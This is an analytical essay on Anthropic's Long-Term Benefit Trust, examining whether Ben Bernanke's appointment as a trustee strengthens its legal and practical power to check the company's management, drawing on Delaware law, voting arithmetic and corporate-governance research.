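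The listing therefore made it much easier to bring a case. A charity or a group of worried employees could now own enough stock to sue. They would probably have to own it before the decision they objected to, because Delaware generally requires this when stockholders sue on a company's behalf.

A lawsuit against the directors would still be very hard to win. Informed directors with no conflict of interest are protected if even one person of sound judgement would approve their decision. They are also unlikely to owe damages, so a plaintiff could realistically hope for no more than an order to change course, which might come after the model had been released.

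The same rules protect cautious directors. An investor who sued them for holding back a profitable model would probably lose too. The law therefore gives a board a good deal of freedom to be careful but does little to make it so.

The Trust can't bring such a case itself, because its single Class T share is far below the threshold, and joining other stockholders would add nothing to their total. The trustees' financial independence makes them more trustworthy, but it also keeps them from suing over the mission they are supposed to protect. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund owns about 5% of the company, easily enough to sue, but it would be suing the company that gave it the shares.

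The trustees can go to court to defend their own powers. Delaware lets any stockholder, however small, ask a judge to decide whether a director was validly elected or removed. The trustees could use that right if Anthropic refused to recognise a director they had properly elected. But if that director took her seat and then voted to neglect the mission, they could only remove and replace her.

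## Does a trustee as prominent as Bernanke change anything?

Ben Bernanke's appointment did not change Anthropic's charter or, as far as anyone has reported, the trust agreement. Anthropic did rewrite its charter that autumn, but for its stock market listing. Bernanke has one of at most five votes, and his fame gives it no extra legal weight.

The weight of Bernanke's vote has depended more on the number of empty seats than on who he is. Suppose the trustees decide by simple majority and each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no. With three trustees, as in September 2026, his vote decides the result whenever the other two disagree, which is half the time. With four or five trustees, it decides the result 37.5% of the time. Real trustees don't vote at random, but by this measure Bernanke gained more formal power from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's departure in August than from his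 Nobel Prize.

Any extra influence must therefore come from what he can persuade people to do, or from what they fear he might say.

### The cost of ignoring him

The Next Web reported the main argument for a famous trustee, that his name "raises the reputational cost of ignoring them", but did not explain how. Anthropic's managers can ignore a trustee's advice in private without hurting their reputation, because nobody outside will know. They risk their reputation only if he might go public, most dramatically by resigning and giving his reasons.

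Such a resignation could cost Anthropic's co-founders a lot of money. On Lichtenberg's figures, each co-founder's ordinary shares were worth some $20 billion at the offer price, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $1 billion on paper. The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody knows how investors would react. But if a former Federal Reserve chair said that Anthropic had hidden a danger, it would lead the news, while the same accusation from a little-known academic might not.

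Bernanke can resign in protest only if he knows that something is wrong. The company holds most of the information, and a trustee can't resign over a safety report he never saw or didn't know how to question.

He also has to be free to explain why he resigned. Trustees see confidential material and have probably promised to protect it. The disclosure rules for directors who resign in protest don't seem to cover trustees. Bernanke could resign over a disagreement but say he wanted more time for research, and people would believe him because he is 72.

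Finally, Bernanke has to be willing to resign in protest, or to threaten to. A trustee can resign only once and loses his vote when he does. The remaining trustees then choose his successor in consultation with the company he has just criticised. A private threat to resign is therefore more useful than a resignation, and it was probably most powerful between July and November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. No one has reported that Bernanke made such a threat.

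Bernanke's record suggests that he prefers persuasion to formal dissent. As a Federal Reserve governor from 2002 to 2005, he never cast a dissenting vote on interest rates, but he argued publicly for an explicit inflation target, which the chairman, Alan Greenspan, resisted. The Fed adopted a target in 2012, when Bernanke was chairman. If he behaves the same way at Anthropic, he could have real influence over several years without a public dispute.

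He has also criticised an institution that asked for his opinion. The Bank of England brought him in to review its forecasting in 2023, and in April 2024 he reported that some of its software was badly out of date and made 12 recommendations. This is encouraging, but the Bank had commissioned a public report and given him access to its staff to write it. Anthropic's trustees have no known duty to publish such a report.

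### Does it help that he has no career to protect?

Bernanke has already held the most important job in his profession, so he doesn't need Anthropic's managers to recommend him for another. A person familiar with the matter told Weinberg and Pau that trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That is a lot for part-time work, and it could make some trustees reluctant to lose their seats, but Bernanke is unlikely to depend on the money.

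In 2015 Bernanke became an adviser to the hedge fund Citadel and to PIMCO, a large bond investor. If he still advises either, the Trust would need to know whether that firm trades Anthropic's securities or lends to its suppliers. The ban on trustees owning Anthropic stock would not by itself cover the holdings of a firm that a trustee advises.

Having no career to protect may also matter less than it appears. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) examines how individual independent directors voted at listed Chinese companies between 2004 and 2012. It compares directors of the same company who voted on the same proposals, because troubled companies may attract different kinds of directors. Directors with more of a career ahead of them were more likely to dissent, and dissenters went on to gain more outside positions and face a lower risk of regulatory penalties.

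The argument for Bernanke assumes the opposite. Ambitious directors had a reason to oppose management because other people could see them do it and reward them. A retired person has less to fear from a dispute but also less to gain. Because the Trust does not publish its votes, even an ambitious trustee lacks that incentive. Publishing them would give younger trustees a reason to oppose management, and might do more for independence than electing retired people.

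Bernanke has a reputation to protect, which should make him careful, because accounts of his life would mention any disaster Anthropic caused while he was a trustee. But he has also lent the company his name, so he may be slow to admit that he misjudged it.

### What an expert on crises can see

Bernanke is an expert on how economic crises spread. In a 1983 paper on the Great Depression, he argued that when banks failed, their knowledge of which borrowers to trust was lost. New lenders could not quickly replace it, so sound businesses lost access to credit and the slump lasted longer. A July column on 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, applied this argument to AI, saying that job losses could spread from companies to households and then to other industries, so counting replaced jobs would miss much of the damage.

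The analogy is loose, but it suggests a useful question for a trustee. Anthropic can study whether Claude does a particular task better than an accountant. Someone with Bernanke's background would also ask what happens to mortgages, local taxes and training if thousands of employers stop hiring accountants in the same year.

Bernanke's knowledge of banking is relevant too. The Next Web noted that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed regulators, who were watching for threats to the banking system. A trustee who has managed a credit panic might be the first to ask what would happen if the suppliers that lend to Anthropic and own its stock all wanted to reduce their exposure at once.

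Expertise does not guarantee that he would see a crisis coming, though. In March 2007, Bernanke told Congress that the effects of trouble in risky mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". He was wrong about one of the most important questions in his own field even with the Fed's staff to help him, and he will have far less help in judging an AI company.

His views on AI and work have also varied. The 凤凰网 column quotes him as saying in 2019 that AI differed from earlier inventions and might replace even some surgeons. An interviewer asked him about AI and jobs in Issues in Science and Technology's *Real policymaking involves a lot of other things besides pure technical analysis* (2023). According to the column, he compared the worry to that of English weavers who smashed mechanical looms, and pointed out that centuries of progress had not produced mass unemployment.

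That is calmer than the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has predicted that AI could replace up to half of white-collar jobs within a few years, according to Wallstreetcn's coverage of the appointment. Bernanke may have changed his mind since 2023, and he reportedly named white-collar work as one of his main concerns when he joined. If he hasn't, he will disagree with the company's management because he is less worried than they are.

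Bernanke has, surprisingly, endorsed a book about the danger that AI could escape human control. Kingston noted the endorsement in his comment on the Trust's make-up. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Bernanke called it clearly written and compelling, and recommended it.

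Bernanke's endorsement of the book is evidence that he doesn't see AI only as a question about jobs, and safety researchers at Anthropic may find him easier to approach than his background suggests. But he can praise the book without agreeing with it, and someone who fully accepted its argument would have trouble justifying Anthropic's existence.

Bernanke's knowledge helps only if the trustees discuss the right questions before decisions are final. Quartz described economic analysis as his main contribution, and he could do that well without acting as a check on management. He might even end up defending research he had helped shape.

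### Will he attract other strong people?

Bernanke could make it easier to recruit other trustees. A good candidate who doubts that the Trust matters may take it more seriously because he joined, and he could call people who would not answer a recruiter. No commentator on his appointment seems to have made this argument, but it is plausible because the Trust has had trouble keeping its seats full.

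There is little sign of the effect so far. The trustees elected one new colleague, Christopher Stubbs, in the three and a half months after Bernanke joined. In the statement that Kahn quoted, Stubbs said that as a grandfather he wanted to help ensure that AI benefits humanity in the long term, and he did not mention Bernanke. The Trust's vacant board seat was also still empty in late October.

Bernanke should help a lot if the trustees want to recruit other senior figures from government and business. He probably does less to attract an AI safety researcher, who would be more interested in the Trust's access to models and its power to act on what it finds.

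### Can a famous name do harm?

The opposing argument is that Bernanke's reputation makes outsiders trust rules that do not deserve their trust. The Next Web described the appointment as a "deliberate" signal meant to gain credibility, though it also considered his expertise relevant. Wallstreetcn wrote that observers saw the appointment as an important step in making Anthropic's public mission more believable, and that the quality of the company's governance would directly affect its listing. The 凤凰网 column said Bernanke had raised the company's standing so much that nobody could now stop it from going public, then insisted that Anthropic did not need an economist for decoration.

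The timing supports the suspicion. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its listing about five weeks before it announced Bernanke's appointment, and it published the trust agreement only in October, three and a half months after the announcement. In the meantime, investors and journalists could read about his Nobel Prize but not the contract that set out his powers. This doesn't prove that Anthropic chose him for the listing, since the trustees elected him and a seat had been empty for months.

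Theranos is the standard warning about relying on impressive names. The blood-testing company's board included two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and the general James Mattis. They helped make it look trustworthy, but few of its directors knew anything about laboratory medicine, and its technology did not work. When Shultz's grandson, who worked there, warned him about the tests, Shultz believed the founder. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic, whose products plainly work, but it is fairer as a warning to trustees, who also have to decide whether to believe a founder or a worried employee on a subject they did not study.

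*Why Do Firms Appoint CEOs as Outside Directors?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010) tested something close to the critics' suspicion. Using appointments to American boards from 1989 to 2002, it compared outside directors who were running other companies, usually the most sought-after kind, with other outside directors. Share prices rose more when a company appointed its first outside director who was a chief executive elsewhere than when it appointed a different kind of outsider. But the researchers found no effect on the company's later operating performance, major decisions or chief executive's pay, except that performance fell when two chief executives sat on each other's boards.

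Investors welcomed the prestigious director, but the company then behaved much as before. This may be because such directors choose to join companies that are already well run. Their arrival would then be a real sign that the company is well run, even though they changed nothing. Bernanke's decision to join may be a similar sign, since he presumably asked hard questions before he accepted and saw documents that the public had not.

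Prominent people are also busy. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2006) followed 508 large American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995, and called a board busy if most of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable and had lower market values relative to their assets. They were also less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. Busy independent boards were no more likely to do so than boards dominated by the company's own managers. Share prices tended to rise when a busy director left.

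*Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan, 2013) found an exception to this pattern at companies that had recently gone public, where busy directors added value. Such companies need advice and contacts, which busy people have, while the largest established companies have more need of someone to watch the managers. Anthropic is newly listed but already larger than nearly all established companies. Bernanke could therefore be an excellent adviser but a weak check on the company.

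These studies apply only partly to the Trust. They measure profits, share prices and dismissals, but the Trust might do its job best by accepting lower profits for safety. The directors in the studies voted on budgets and chief executives, whereas Bernanke votes on who becomes a director. A trustee who pays little attention to an election may leave the wrong director in place for years, while a busy director who skips the papers for one meeting may lead the board to make one bad decision. It is also unclear whether Bernanke is busy in Fich and Shivdasani's sense, since he is a fellow at a think tank and does not run a company.

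Bernanke's reputation could also protect the Trust from investor pressure, a benefit its critics tend to miss. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure hurt the price of its planned share sale, he would not be surprised if the company asked state officials to loosen it. Anthropic might have faced the same temptation. If Bernanke reassured investors who would otherwise have demanded a weaker Trust, his credibility helped preserve the structure, however he votes.

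### What has he done since July?

Bernanke appears to have made no public statement as a trustee since the announcement. When the Trust elected Stubbs in October, Kahn reported praise only from Daniela Amodei and from Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair. The trustees comment as a group in Anthropic's public benefit report, so their commentary reveals little about any one of them.

Bernanke was a trustee during some important decisions. Cuéllar left the trust to work for Anthropic, which Bernanke had just begun to oversee, the company's stockholders considered giving the founders a majority of the general vote, and the trustees chose Stubbs. Bernanke presumably voted on Stubbs and had a chance to comment on the other two decisions. His position on all three is unknown.

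Bernanke's silence so far doesn't show whether he is an active or a passive trustee. Five months is a short time, and for much of it Anthropic was selling shares, when lawyers usually tell everyone connected with a company to say very little.

### What would show influence?

The clearest sign would be a published disagreement. The Trust could use its next yearly commentary to name a decision it opposed and explain why, or Bernanke could publish his own statement. Even a mild dissent would show that he was free to speak, which outsiders can't be sure of now.

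Removing a director or electing an AI safety specialist to the board would be stronger evidence that the Trust is willing to act, but weaker evidence about Bernanke, because the vote would be secret. Outsiders could give Bernanke some of the credit only if he or another trustee said how the decision was made.

A contested election would be harder for the company to keep quiet. The nominating committee must approve the candidate for one of the Trust's four board seats. If the trustees stood by a candidate the committee had rejected, Anthropic's employees would decide, and they would all know that the trustees had defied management. Bernanke could then make the case for the candidate to several thousand employees better than most other trustees could.

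Bernanke's first one-year term should end around July 2027. If he stays, Anthropic may not announce it, since it doesn't seem to have announced Shah's re-elections. If he leaves after a year, his explanation, or the lack of one, will be the first public evidence of what he thought of the job.
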